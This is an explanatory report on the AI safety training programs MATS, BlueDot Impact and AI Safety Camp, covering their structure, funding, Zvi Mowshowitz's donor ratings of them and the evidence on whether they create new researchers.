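# The heads of MATS, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp, and Zvi Mowshowitz's view of funding talent programs

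## What the three programs do and who runs them

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The field is still small. Ryan Kidd, who heads one of its largest training programs, has estimated that 2,000 to 4,000 people work in it full time. MATS, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp all aim to increase that number. MATS pays selected researchers to work full time under a mentor. BlueDot teaches free online courses to thousands of people, and AI Safety Camp assembles remote teams who work on a project alongside a job or a degree.

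Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, assessed charities for prospective donors in two guides, the Big Nonprofits Posts of 2024 and 2025. He also rated applicants in 2021, 2024 and 2025 for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant process funded largely by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Mowshowitz calls organizations "talent funnels" if their main product is people ready to work in a field, and he doubted that extra donations should go to them.

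### MATS

MATS has trained researchers since late 2021. Its name used to stand for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. MATS calls its participants fellows. Most work in Berkeley, and the rest in London.

Applicants to MATS first choose one or more of seven tracks: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. Those who advance then apply to streams within a track, each with its own research agenda and one or more mentors. MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the program page for the latest cohort, compares this to applying to PhD supervisors. Some mentors ask for interviews or coding tests, and others ask for a writing sample. Applicants don't need previous experience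 in AI safety. Kidd has said that MATS accepts about 15% of applicants and that many of those it rejects are already very proficient researchers or engineers.

How fellows get a mentor and a project depends on the stream. Mentors from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, pitch projects to the whole group at the start. Fellows try the projects for about a week, submit their preferences, and from the second week work under the mentor who pitched their project. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley, fellows first match with a mentor, and the two then settle on a project. Other mentors offer a short list of projects or set the direction themselves. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS employee who follows the project and helps when it stalls. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan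 halfway through and present their results at a closing symposium.

MATS scheduled its first autumn cohort for ten weeks, from September 28 to December 4, 2026, as part of its move to three cohorts a year. The next cohort returns to twelve weeks, from January 19 to April 10, 2027, and MATS will pay its fellows $6,400 a month, up from $5,000 in the autumn. MATS will also cover housing, meals and travel, and provide a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month in technical streams.

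After the twelve weeks, fellows can apply for an extension of six to twelve months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of those who apply get it. In its call for the summer 2026 cohort, MATS said that about 75% of all fellows continue. A typical place therefore lasts nine months or more, and any estimate of the cost of training one researcher has to include the extension.

In August 2026 MATS, which became known for working with early-career researchers, also opened a residency for people who already have a substantial body of work. It lasts 6 to 24 months and takes up to 30 people a year. Some come from neighboring fields and need time to build a record in AI safety, some want a two-year staff research post instead of a PhD or postdoc, and some are starting a new organization or research agenda.

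Kidd and Christian Smith, who co-founded MATS, ran it as co-executive directors. Kidd has a doctorate in physics from the University of Queensland, and Smith studied particle physics and pedagogy at Stanford and did research at CERN. MATS now lists Kidd as CEO and president, and Smith as chief operating officer.

The change came in steps during 2026. On January 4, the podcast listing for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026) still gave Kidd the old title. In May, MATS's job advertisement *Head of People* (2026) said MATS was looking for a chief operating officer to oversee all its operational teams. By mid-July, according to MATS's *Head of Finance* (2026), MATS was partway through building a full executive team, and Smith held a post overseeing finance and risk. MATS's *Executive Assistant (Berkeley)* (2026), from September 3, is the first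 dated document to give both current titles.

MATS probably created the new executive posts because it had grown. It had about 45 employees in May and 65 in July, and it said the posts were meant to match its management to its size. Kidd's and Smith's work may have changed less than their titles. In September MATS said that Kidd spent much of his time on fundraising and outside meetings, and Smith on finance and operations. Smith was doing similar work in July under a different title. On its autumn program page, MATS still invites private feedback to "the Co-Executive Directors, Ryan and Christian".

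### BlueDot Impact

BlueDot began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. Its founders were the team behind two courses, one on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work) and one on alternative proteins. They set up a separate organization in 2022 to focus solely on courses, as BlueDot Impact explained when it launched. It has since dropped alternative proteins and now teaches AGI strategy, AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity.

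The courses are free and online, and learners work through the material together in cohorts. BlueDot's founders thought that many capable people already cared about these problems but needed support before they would change careers. The courses were meant to provide that support by letting them meet others in the same position over a sustained period and look at actual jobs together. In 2025 BlueDot began running courses monthly.

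Enrollment grew quickly through 2024. BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 400 participants in the first AI safety course in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. Its 2026 figure, "over 10,000", matches the total for BlueDot's whole history, so it is almost certainly cumulative. If so, subtracting the earlier years leaves somewhat over 5,000 people for 2025 and 2026 together. That is fewer per year than in 2024, although BlueDot had far more money to spend.

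This may be partly because BlueDot now does more than teach. It runs in-person programs and has awarded $12.6 million in grants. It offers up to $20,000 at short notice for a project or event, and between $20,000 and $200,000 to people who want to leave a job for the field, start an organization or cover the subject as journalists. Donors to BlueDot are therefore funding a grantmaker as well as courses.

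Dewi Erwan is BlueDot's CEO. Before BlueDot, Erwan was executive director of Effective Altruism Cambridge, a local group in the movement to find the most effective ways to do good. Hear This Idea's 2022 podcast episode *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* introduced Erwan as one of several co-founders, and another co-founder is still part of BlueDot's leadership. The organization moved its headquarters from London to San Francisco in 2026. It has 20 staff and plans to have 50 within a year.

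### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp's eleventh edition ran online from January to April 2026. For each edition, people propose projects they want to lead. The organizers choose which to host, then publish the list so that others can apply to join a particular team. Leads must take an active part in their project and give it at least ten hours a week. *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, an outside events listing from Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker, reports 27 projects and the same ten-hour weekly commitment for team members, plus a weekly meeting.

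AI Safety Camp hosts a wider range of projects than MATS. Its organizers want future AI systems to be "either reasonably safe or not built at all", so they host campaigns to pause or stop AI development alongside technical research. They also host "deconfusion" work, which aims to clarify the field's basic concepts. One project in the eleventh edition planned to create a YouTube channel for short videos.

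MATS depends on mentors with little time to spare, from places such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. The camp instead looks for thoughtful people who might become well-known researchers later and lets them lead projects now. This makes the camp cheap to run, but the quality of a team's guidance depends on someone who may have little more experience than the rest of the team.

Remmelt Ellen and Robert Kralisch run AI Safety Camp. Ellen coordinates the projects on stopping or pausing AI, and Kralisch coordinates those on conceptual and technical safety research. Linda Linsefors, the third organizer of earlier editions, stepped back before the eleventh but stayed on as an adviser, according to the camp's funding appeal for that edition. Linsefors has since returned to research, and the organizers would like to hire a replacement if donations allow.

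### Budgets and funders

MATS spends about $31 million a year, and its spending has been roughly doubling annually. Its cohorts range from 120 to more than 175 fellows. BlueDot Impact has raised $71 million in all, including $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025, but does not publish its spending. In an older description of itself, it put the total raised at $35 million, so about half of the money has come in since then. AI Safety Camp asked for $126,000 to cover the basic costs of its twelfth edition.

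Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gave $60 million to MATS and $25 million to BlueDot over two to three years, according to notes for a conference talk by the head of the funding platform Manifund (Manifund, 2025). The notes list both as examples of large grants, and that one line is the source of most of the public information about who funds the two larger programs.

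These are round figures from a third party, without grant dates or titles. BlueDot's figure is easy to believe, since BlueDot reports raising exactly $25 million in 2025, though it doesn't name the donor. MATS's figure is harder to reconcile with its budget. If that budget doubled each year to reach $31 million in 2026, MATS spent about $15 million in 2025 and half that in 2024. A grant total of $60 million by 2025 would then be well over twice what it had spent in the previous three years. Either much of the money was meant for 2026 and later, or the figure is imprecise. It would at least be consistent with MATS's advertisement for a head of finance, which listed "funding concentration" among the risks the new hire would have to manage.

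AI Safety Camp has no such backer, and it has come close to shutting down. Before its tenth edition, it told donors that it had frozen a year's worth of salary for three staff and that its operations coordinator had had to leave. The organizers warned that they might put the camp on hold indefinitely if they didn't receive donations.

Part of the trouble was a poor relationship with Open Philanthropy. In a comment on the appeal for the tenth edition, an AI Safety Camp organizer wrote that they had heard that another training organization had to choose research topics Open Philanthropy's staff liked in order to get its funding. The organizer and Linsefors were unwilling to do that. The organizer had also publicly attacked Open Philanthropy for supporting companies that build AGI, and conceded that this had not helped. This is one side's account, and Open Philanthropy may have had other reasons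 for keeping its distance.

The camp survived, and by 2026 its position was better but still not comfortable. SFF agreed to match donations one for one until March 31, up to a remaining $90,000. Ellen asked for the same amount in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, a Manifund appeal that opens with praise from Mowshowitz. With the match, that would bring in $180,000, enough to plan further ahead and look for an additional organizer. In late January, with 41 days to go, the appeal had raised nothing. A separate Every.org page for the camp shows $20,000 raised toward a goal of $110,000.

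For the eleventh AI Safety Camp, the organizers proposed stipends of $1,500 for each project lead and $1,000 for each team member, but only for people who said the money would help their work. They estimated that $230,000 would cover everyone, roughly the cost of 40 leads and 150 team members plus a 9% administration fee. Each month, a MATS fellow receives more than four times a camp lead's entire stipend.

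### Movement between the programs

A person can easily take a BlueDot course to learn the subject, join an AI Safety Camp project to try the work, and then do it full time in a MATS fellowship, though no formal path connects the three programs. Several MATS employees have done something similar. One research manager spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team and changed careers in 2025 after taking part in both BlueDot's courses and AI Safety Camp. At least eight MATS staff mention BlueDot in their biographies, as learners or as teachers, and four mention the camp. But these are employees, most of whom manage research or operations, so their careers don't show how many MATS fellows started in the other two programs.

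BlueDot's leaders also have roles at MATS. MATS's team page lists Connor Campbell, who chairs BlueDot's board, as a board member. Erwan is a mentor in MATS's new founding and field-building track, and MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)* describes two kinds of project he offers fellows. They can develop a strategy for a new organization and use it to raise money, or find ways to bring more exceptional people into AI safety. Suggested targets for recruitment include maths olympiad winners and elite military units.

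## How Mowshowitz reviewed them in 2024 and 2025

Mowshowitz wrote *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024) soon after rating applicants for SFF, and drew heavily on what he learned there. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) combines his findings from the 2024 and 2025 rounds and adds some organizations that applied to neither. SFF's process shaped both guides, particularly by leaving him little time for each charity.

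### How SFF divides its money

Mowshowitz explained in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024) that an applicant must first win over at least one "speculation granter", who can make quick early grants. Applications that attract at least $10,000 from these granters go on to the main round. In 2024 twelve recommenders rated them, six in a main track, three in a fairness track and three in a freedom track. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Mowshowitz in the freedom track, as does its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). He gave extra weight to applications that bore directly on freedom, but looked at all of them.

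Recommenders draw up a curve for each applicant, showing how much another dollar would be worth at each level of funding. For example, they can value an applicant's first $100,000 very highly and anything beyond that at close to nothing. Tallinn and the other funders then decide how much money each recommender will direct. Mowshowitz said his share in 2024 was on the order of $1 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to distribute $19.86 million in the whole round, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024).

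The recommenders then take turns. On each turn, $1,000 of the recommender's money goes to the applicant they value most, given what every applicant has received so far. This continues until the money runs out.

An invented example shows how harsh this can be. Suppose a recommender has $12,000 to give and likes three research groups equally. The first $1,000 to each group is worth 100 points, and every further $1,000 to the same group is worth one point less than the one before. The first $1,000 to a training program is worth 95 points. Each group's first four grants of $1,000 are worth 100, 99, 98 and 97 points, so each group gets $4,000 and the training program gets nothing, even though the recommender rated its first $1,000 only 5% lower than theirs. The program would come into contention only after the groups had received $15,000 between them.

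The program can still get money from a second recommender. Suppose this one values its first $1,000 at 120 points, more than anything else in the round. That recommender would spend their first turn on the program, and probably several more, which is why Mowshowitz wrote that finding a champion is mostly what matters. But each grant from the champion also lowers the value of the program's next $1,000 to the first recommender, so if you expect others to fund a whole category, you have good reason to spend your own money elsewhere.

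Mowshowitz's biggest decision about priorities in 2024 was to mark down talent funnels strongly, along with other organizations that support the field instead of doing its research or policy work, partly because he expected others to favor them. He was right about MATS. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research* (2024) records two grants to the program that June totaling $3.4 million, roughly three times what Mowshowitz had for all his choices. He took the same approach in 2025. A talent program could therefore get a low SFF rating from him even if he had found nothing wrong with it.

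### How much time he had

Mowshowitz had well over 100 applications to rate in 2024, and compared the job to blitz chess. He read most of them once, looked at some of the links and documents, and stopped there if an applicant seemed very unlikely to reach his bar for funding. For others he emailed people who might know the work, and sometimes he had a phone call, usually for 30 to 60 minutes. He doesn't say which applicants got the closer look. He had already marked down talent funnels as a category, so he probably read most of their applications only once.

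He felt most confident when he had a single signal that would be very hard to fake, such as an accomplishment he could verify or someone he trusted who worked on a project or vouched for it. He admitted that this favored insiders and that he probably hadn't corrected for it enough. MATS and AI Safety Camp may well have benefited, since so many people in the field have taken part in one of them or know someone who has. Because of the separate tracks, he could compare notes with only two other recommenders.

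The workload has since grown. Mowshowitz served for a fourth time in 2026 and reported in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that more than 200 applications had passed the first filter. SFF expects recommenders to spend 30 hours, or nine minutes per application. He has consistently spent more than that, sometimes several times more, but he still thought the process "was clearly breaking down".

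In *SFF is very suboptimal*, another recommender from that round was also unhappy with the process but judged its funding decisions moderately good. The recommender estimated that the decisions probably achieved more than half of what a better system could have done with the same budget. Mowshowitz accepted the specific criticisms but still viewed SFF positively overall. He planned a third guide for 2026 but didn't find the time, as he explained in *Giving Tuesday* (2026), so the 2025 guide is still the latest.

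### What the labels mean

Nearly every entry in the guides has one label for funding needed and another for confidence. Funding needed is "low" if less than about $250,000 could probably cover everything the organization needs, "medium" if that would take up to about $2 million, and "high" if the organization could probably make good use of more than $2 million. Mowshowitz kept these thresholds in 2025, although by then many more organizations had grown enough to be labeled "high".

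A reader of the 2025 guide objected that the label "low" is misleading, because people who skim the guide may conclude that a small organization doesn't need their money even when it will soon have to close without donations. The objection is a good one. AI Safety Camp has nearly closed for lack of money, yet the basic costs of its twelfth edition are only about half the ceiling for "low". The label measures how much money an organization can absorb, so a donor who wants to know how urgently it needs the money has to ask.

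"Low" still means that an organization could use more money. When an organization had all it could use for the time being, Mowshowitz wrote "none", as he did in 2025 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also told donors not to worry much about modest overfunding, because it relieves organizations of the pressure to raise money. He warned them against giving only to groups in danger, because that rewards organizations for putting their most valuable work at risk.

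The confidence label describes how sure Mowshowitz was of his own judgment. "High" means he had enough information to be confident that an organization was at least a good pick. "Medium" and "low" mean he was less sure, often only because he hadn't had time to investigate, and that donors should do more research. He still considered a "low" rating high praise. Most of the organizations that applied to SFF in 2024 didn't make that year's guide.

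These labels are advice to outside donors and can differ from what Mowshowitz did with SFF's money. In 2025 he gave a high confidence label to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which passes donations on to other projects, although he had decided not to fund any such organization through SFF. The labels are also rough. Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that he had moved the Existential Risk Observatory, a small group that studies how a pause in AI development might work, down to low confidence, but its label still read "medium".

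### AI Safety Camp

Mowshowitz gave AI Safety Camp the same labels in both years, low for funding needed and high for confidence. He called it the gold standard for this type of program "by all accounts". He liked its format and thought it could achieve far more than its cost would suggest. He wrote that if he were going to back any of the talent funnels, he would start with the camp. His phrasing suggests that he hadn't put SFF money into any of them.

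His 2025 assessment repeats the 2024 one word for word, and only the instructions for donating changed. He still listed Linsefors, who stepped back before the eleventh edition, as one of the leaders.

Mowshowitz had said his confidence would be somewhat lower in organizations he had last investigated in 2024 and heard nothing about since. He seems to have applied this to the Talos Network, a policy fellowship program, whose rating dropped from medium to low while its description stayed the same. AI Safety Camp kept its high rating. He may have heard good things about it since, or he may have left the entry alone, so counting the camp's 2024 and 2025 entries as two separate endorsements would be a mistake.

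Both entries rest mainly on reputation. Mowshowitz gave no figures on what participants did afterward and named no project that had impressed him. Praise from people who know the field is evidence that the camp is well run, and for a program this cheap it may be enough to justify a small donation. But it is much weaker evidence about what participants would have done without the camp, because the people praising it would rarely know that.

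### MATS

Mowshowitz rated MATS high for funding needed and medium for confidence in both years. In 2024 he wrote that it was "by all accounts very good" at what it did and also benefited the organizations around it. But he recommended it "if (and only if)" a donor wants to support people starting out in alignment research, and he thought those donors should absolutely fund it.

In 2025 he added that MATS's latest recruits were "outstanding" and that the program especially helps people moving from other professions. He left both of MATS's labels unchanged. By then he was somewhat less skeptical of talent funnels in general.

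He didn't explain why his confidence was only medium. Neither entry criticizes how MATS is run, so the rating may reflect doubt about whether more training is the best use of a donation. He called that "a question of prioritization" and left the decision to donors.

The praise for MATS's recruits is the only new evidence about quality in the 2025 entries for the two programs. It is hard to interpret because outstanding recruits are more likely to do valuable work afterward, but would also have been more likely to enter the field without MATS.

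Mowshowitz used evidence about results when he had it. In 2025 he looked at where people went after Principles of Intelligence (formerly PIBBSS), a fellowship program for new alignment researchers. Most ended up in positions that didn't require additional support, largely because they had been relatively senior to begin with. He concluded that the program was a better bet than many similar programs, but he wanted to see bigger successes and gave it low confidence. He offered no comparable breakdown for MATS or AI Safety Camp.

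### BlueDot Impact

Neither guide has an entry for BlueDot Impact. Mowshowitz gave many reasons why an organization might be missing. It might have asked him to leave it out, or he might not have known about it or not known enough to list it confidently. With more time, he would have included some other organizations in the 2024 guide. In 2025 he also set a higher bar, especially for new additions, because the guide was already very long.

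BlueDot may also have been left out for less flattering reasons. In 2025 Mowshowitz silently omitted organizations that he considered a poor choice for extra donations even within their own area, and those that he thought wouldn't benefit from his full opinion. The guides don't indicate which of these reasons, if any, applies to BlueDot. His general doubts about talent funnels are relevant to its courses, but they aren't an assessment of BlueDot itself.

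Mowshowitz kept his most negative opinions to himself, so donors can't use the guides to find out which programs he thinks are bad. But his praise for MATS and AI Safety Camp is probably sincere, because he said in 2025 that he was giving his full opinion of every organization he listed, and some of those opinions were lukewarm. For example, he wrote that he was "not high on" the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, another talent funnel.

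## What alumni records and outside evaluations show

Mowshowitz gave no figures on what people did after MATS or AI Safety Camp, but both programs and BlueDot have published some. Most describe where alumni work now. A donor also needs to know how many would be working there without the program, and only two studies include a serious attempt to find out: BlueDot's review of its 2022 course and an outside evaluation of AI Safety Camp.

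### MATS

MATS reported when advertising its summer 2026 cohort that its 446 fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers, that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% had co-founded AI safety startups. By its call for autumn 2026, it reported more than 500 researchers, 200 papers and 12,300 citations. MATS also says its alumni helped found more than 30 organizations and research teams, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior. Apollo's CEO, Marius Hobbhahn, says it almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS.

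Eric Dhan of MATS specified in another notice for the summer cohort that the 80% and 10% cover only alumni who graduated before 2025. It makes sense to leave out recent fellows, many of whom may still be on a MATS extension, but the 80% therefore doesn't describe all 446. MATS didn't explain in these notices how it found out where people worked.

MATS was more open about an earlier survey, from 2024, which 72 alumni of its first four programs answered, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% were working or interning in alignment or in AI control, which tries to prevent harm from AI systems even if they are misaligned. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together that is 78% of respondents, or 56 people. Among all of the roughly 157 alumni, the share in the field could have been anywhere from 36%, if nobody who didn't reply was in it, to 90%, if all of them were. The later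 figure of 80% is well within that range, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

The survey didn't separate AI companies from nonprofits, government or universities. When a reader asked about this, MATS replied that alumni on the companies' safety teams generally counted themselves as working on alignment, and that it was researching everyone's employer separately. One respondent reported doing capabilities research, and two more alumni did so after MATS closed the data.

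A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 responses. MATS warned that the results skew heavily toward engaged and successful alumni. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger résumé and a reference help someone get a job over other candidates but don't make them a better researcher.

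MATS also asks fellows and mentors for ratings. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported mentors' ratings in their retrospective on the winter 2023–24 program, which had 63 participants and 20 mentors. The mentors, who had chosen the participants themselves, predicted that 77% of those they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get an offer from a safety team at an AI lab, and 16% could found a research organization.

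MATS asked a more useful question at the start of that program, which was what participants would most likely have done that winter without MATS. Of those who answered, 24% said they would have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they would have done it with one. So up to 37% would have been doing alignment research anyway, though often with less support. Another 21% said they would have worked at a technology company in a job unrelated to alignment.

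### BlueDot Impact

BlueDot Impact says that hundreds of its graduates now work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. It has also claimed that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months". Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, checked how 17 training programs measure their results. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), she objected that BlueDot didn't define an impactful role, say how many graduates the percentage covered or explain its method. The figure is of little use to donors without these details.

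BlueDot has published better data on individual courses. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) reported that 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project, up from 36% in the March course. BlueDot rated 56% of the submitted projects high-quality, so about 28% of participants produced a high-quality project. If BlueDot's totals of people trained include everyone who started a course, many of those people probably never finished a project.

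The most informative study is BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*. BlueDot's founders had offered places to 342 people, 18 of whom already worked on AI safety. In early 2024 BlueDot searched for all 342 online and sent them a survey. By then 123 of them, or 36%, were working on AI safety roughly full time.

BlueDot checked the original applications of the 105 newcomers and found that 85 had already wanted to work in AI safety. It estimated that the course had helped those 85 find good roles sooner, and that most of the other 20 wouldn't have entered the field without it. The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. That is about £1,400 per newcomer, or £7,500 if only the 20 are counted.

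Checking plans that people wrote down before a course is better than asking them years later what changed their minds, but it can still mislead in both directions. Some of the 20 might have found the field without the course, especially after ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and made AI a much more common topic. Some of the 85 might have given up without it, because many people who plan to change careers never do.

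### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp paid the consultancy Arb Research $10,000 to evaluate it. The report, by Holton and Yagudin, came out in January 2024. Arb's directors had attended the camp and had friends among its participants, so they left the investigation to Holton. The camp's organizers could comment before publication.

Holton's main evidence was the publication records of 101 people who took part in the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all of which ran online. Of these, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting work from their camp project. Holton then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whom the camp had plausibly turned toward AI safety.

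In a survey of 24 AI Safety Camp alumni, four (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. Respondents were only about a tenth of everyone who had attended, and the rate falls to 1.6% if the camp made no difference to any of the others. Holton settled on an estimate of 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

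To estimate the cost per new researcher, Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000. Each researcher would cost $6,000 with the smallest budget and a 10% conversion rate, or $60,000 with the largest budget and a 5% rate. Their headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 leaves out both extremes because it pairs the smallest budget with the 5% rate and the largest with the 10% rate. That pairing implies that a better-funded camp would convert twice as many people, which they had no evidence for.

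The range still fits the camp's current finances. With 100 participants, the $126,000 it requested for its twelfth edition would come to between $12,600 and $25,200 per researcher, or about $78,000 at the survey's lowest rate of 1.6%.

Holton and Yagudin didn't try to judge the quality of anyone's research, but they named some of the people they counted, such as Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood Research, and Alex Mallen, who went to the research group EleutherAI. According to the camp's own list, alumni went on to jobs or internships at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Redwood, and they include founders of Apollo Research, the Existential Risk Observatory and BlueDot. Follow-on projects raised about $600,000 in outside grants.

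Small changes in assumptions can greatly change the estimated value of a new researcher. In the comments on the evaluation, one of its authors first estimated that $1 million for the camp would buy 333 years of research, assuming ten years of work from each person it converted. After a reader objected, the author cut the estimate to about 75 years by discounting each later year by 20% and assuming that only half of the converts would become research scientists. If they took three years to get started, the estimate would halve again.

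### Kidd's objection

Holton and Yagudin couldn't find comparable data for MATS, so they compared the camp with the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many grants to individuals. The fund's grants for people learning to do AI safety research averaged $53,000 a year, so the camp would cost less per new researcher even if every grant had produced one. They also compared the cost of creating a researcher, about $40,000, with the cost of paying an existing one for a year, about $80,000, and tentatively favored creating new ones. But they warned that a donor pays twice if the new researcher then needs a grant from that same donor.

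Kidd replied in the comments that the comparison with an existing researcher's salary was false, because someone has to train researchers before anyone can fund them. He believed mentorship was the scarcest resource. He expected MATS's money to achieve substantially less if it all went to independent researchers through the Long-Term Future Fund.

More fundamentally, Kidd rejected conversion as the main test for MATS. He wrote that much of its value comes from helping people who might enter the field anyway become competent much sooner. Without MATS, he thought, they would apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope a potential mentor answered their emails.

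An organizer of the camp accepted this as a description of MATS but not of the camp, whose participants often have a job and want to try research on the side. The organizer also disliked Kidd's suggestion of judging each program by how well it performs its stage of a pipeline. Camp participants are at many different stages, and one person who led a project one year returned the next as a participant in another.

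Kidd's argument is reasonable, but it needs evidence about time, and MATS has little. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. The survey also found that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. This looks like a stronger result, but MATS combined the two answers into a single figure, which doesn't show how many alumni said "probably".

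### Why placement rates overstate the effect

If the 80% applied to all 446 fellows, about 357 of them would be working in AI safety or security. If half of those would have entered the field without MATS, the program added about 178 people. The one-half figure is invented, and the estimate depends almost entirely on it. BlueDot credited its 2022 course with at most 20 of the 123 graduates who were working in the field, or 16%. Applying that share to the 357 MATS fellows would give about 58 people.

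A high share of MATS fellows would probably have entered alignment research without the program. MATS looks for people who already know the field and want a career in it. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters argued that such people are the most likely to have entered the field on their own, so MATS may be reporting the results of its selection as the effect of its program. This evidence is suggestive, but people willing to attend MATS without a stipend might not have been able to become researchers without the program.

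Helping the 178 people who would have entered anyway also has some value to a donor. If MATS got each of them started six months earlier, it added about 89 years of research, on top of what the other 178 or so people did. Kidd's argument depends on whether MATS saved them six months or two weeks.

Thomas-Walters also pointed out that a new researcher adds to the field only if someone equally good wouldn't otherwise have taken the job. If half of the 178 jobs would have gone to equally good candidates anyway, the gain falls to 89 people. None of the 17 programs has published anything on this, and finding out would mean asking employers.

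This uncertainty also affects cost estimates. If MATS spends $31 million a year on three cohorts of 120 to 175 fellows, each fellow costs roughly $59,000 to $86,000. If 80% work in the field and half of those wouldn't have otherwise, each added researcher costs about $150,000 to $215,000. That is many times the estimate for AI Safety Camp, but MATS's money also pays for months of full-time research, and Holton counted camp participants with as little as one later publication. Neither estimate includes mentors' time. Almost all the MATS mentors whom Rocket and colleagues surveyed said that taking on another participant would have slowed their own projects.

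Adding up the programs' successes would often count the same people more than once. Apollo Research and Leap Labs appear on both MATS's and AI Safety Camp's lists of organizations founded by alumni. One commenter on the Arb evaluation started at the camp, took BlueDot's AI Safety Fundamentals course alongside it, then attended two rounds of MATS before doing independent research on a grant. All three programs can list that person as an alumnus who entered the field.

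This can happen even if every program is honest about its effect. Suppose someone would have given up if either the camp or MATS had been missing. Each program can truthfully say that it added a researcher, but there is only one. Kidd mentioned the Shapley value, a method that averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. Here it would give each program half the credit. In practice nobody knows who needed which program, and Kidd called the method hard to apply.

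### Following people who just missed a place

Programs could learn much more by tracking the applicants they narrowly rejected. Thomas-Walters proposed a regression discontinuity design, which economists have used to study research grants and startup accelerators. Researchers rank applicants by score and look for a sudden jump in results at the admission cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be about equally capable, so if many more of those just above it are working full time on AI safety 18 months later, the program probably caused the difference. LinkedIn and publication records would supply most of the data without another survey.

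The method works only if scores near the cutoff are a poor guide to which applicants are better, and MATS's own data suggest they are. MATS (2026) analyzed its selection process and found that applicants' submissions explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in, but not how well participants did.

MATS also has a natural comparison group in the applicants on its waiting list. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, and it made around 120 offers and waitlisted another 63. Comparing all the fellows with everyone on the waiting list could reliably detect a gap of about 20 percentage points in the share who end up in the field, but would probably miss a smaller one. Restricting the comparison to the closest cases would leave even fewer people, so Thomas-Walters suggested that several programs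 pool their data.

The study would also have to use the cutoff in the ranked list that each mentor or research stream draws up, because applicants who only just pass MATS's central scoring almost never get an offer. Some people who miss out will get in later. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Others will join a different fellowship, and the study would then measure how much better MATS is than that fellowship.

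One commenter, who had helped select participants for the training program ML4Good, objected that a study of borderline applicants would never include the best ones. The commenter expected the best three participants in a group of 15 to achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the very best applicants are the most likely to succeed without a program. For a donor deciding whether to pay for extra places, the borderline applicants are the right ones to study, because they would fill those places.

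None of the 17 programs in the audit, which included MATS, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp, had published a comparison of this kind. Only two had published a response rate for the survey behind their results. Thomas-Walters noticed that only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside evaluation and published it in full. Kidd thought this was because the camp had struggled to raise funds, while better-funded programs had less reason to pay for an evaluation. He said Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times, but it hasn't published the results, so other donors can't check them.

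Another commenter suggested that MATS pick one cohort at random from its best applicants. Kidd was reluctant because mentors volunteer their time and want to choose their own fellows, and because the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, which he considers a long time when advanced AI may be only a few years away. These are fair objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to checking what happened to applicants MATS has already rejected. Kidd said MATS was working on an updated impact analysis. ML4Good published its own assessment in response to the audit and plans to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

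## Whether AI safety lacks trained people

Mowshowitz's main doubt about talent funnels is that even a well-run program that reliably produced new safety researchers would add little if nobody could afford to employ them.

### Mowshowitz's argument

As an SFF recommender in 2021, Mowshowitz had more money than excellent places to put it. Developing talent made sense to him then, so he sought out and funded Emergent Ventures India, which gives small grants to promising individuals. By 2024 SFF had more than twice as many applications, their quality was higher, and nearly every applicant wanted to expand. Looking at these organizations, he saw no lack of good people but, if anything, "a shortage of ability to put that talent to good use".

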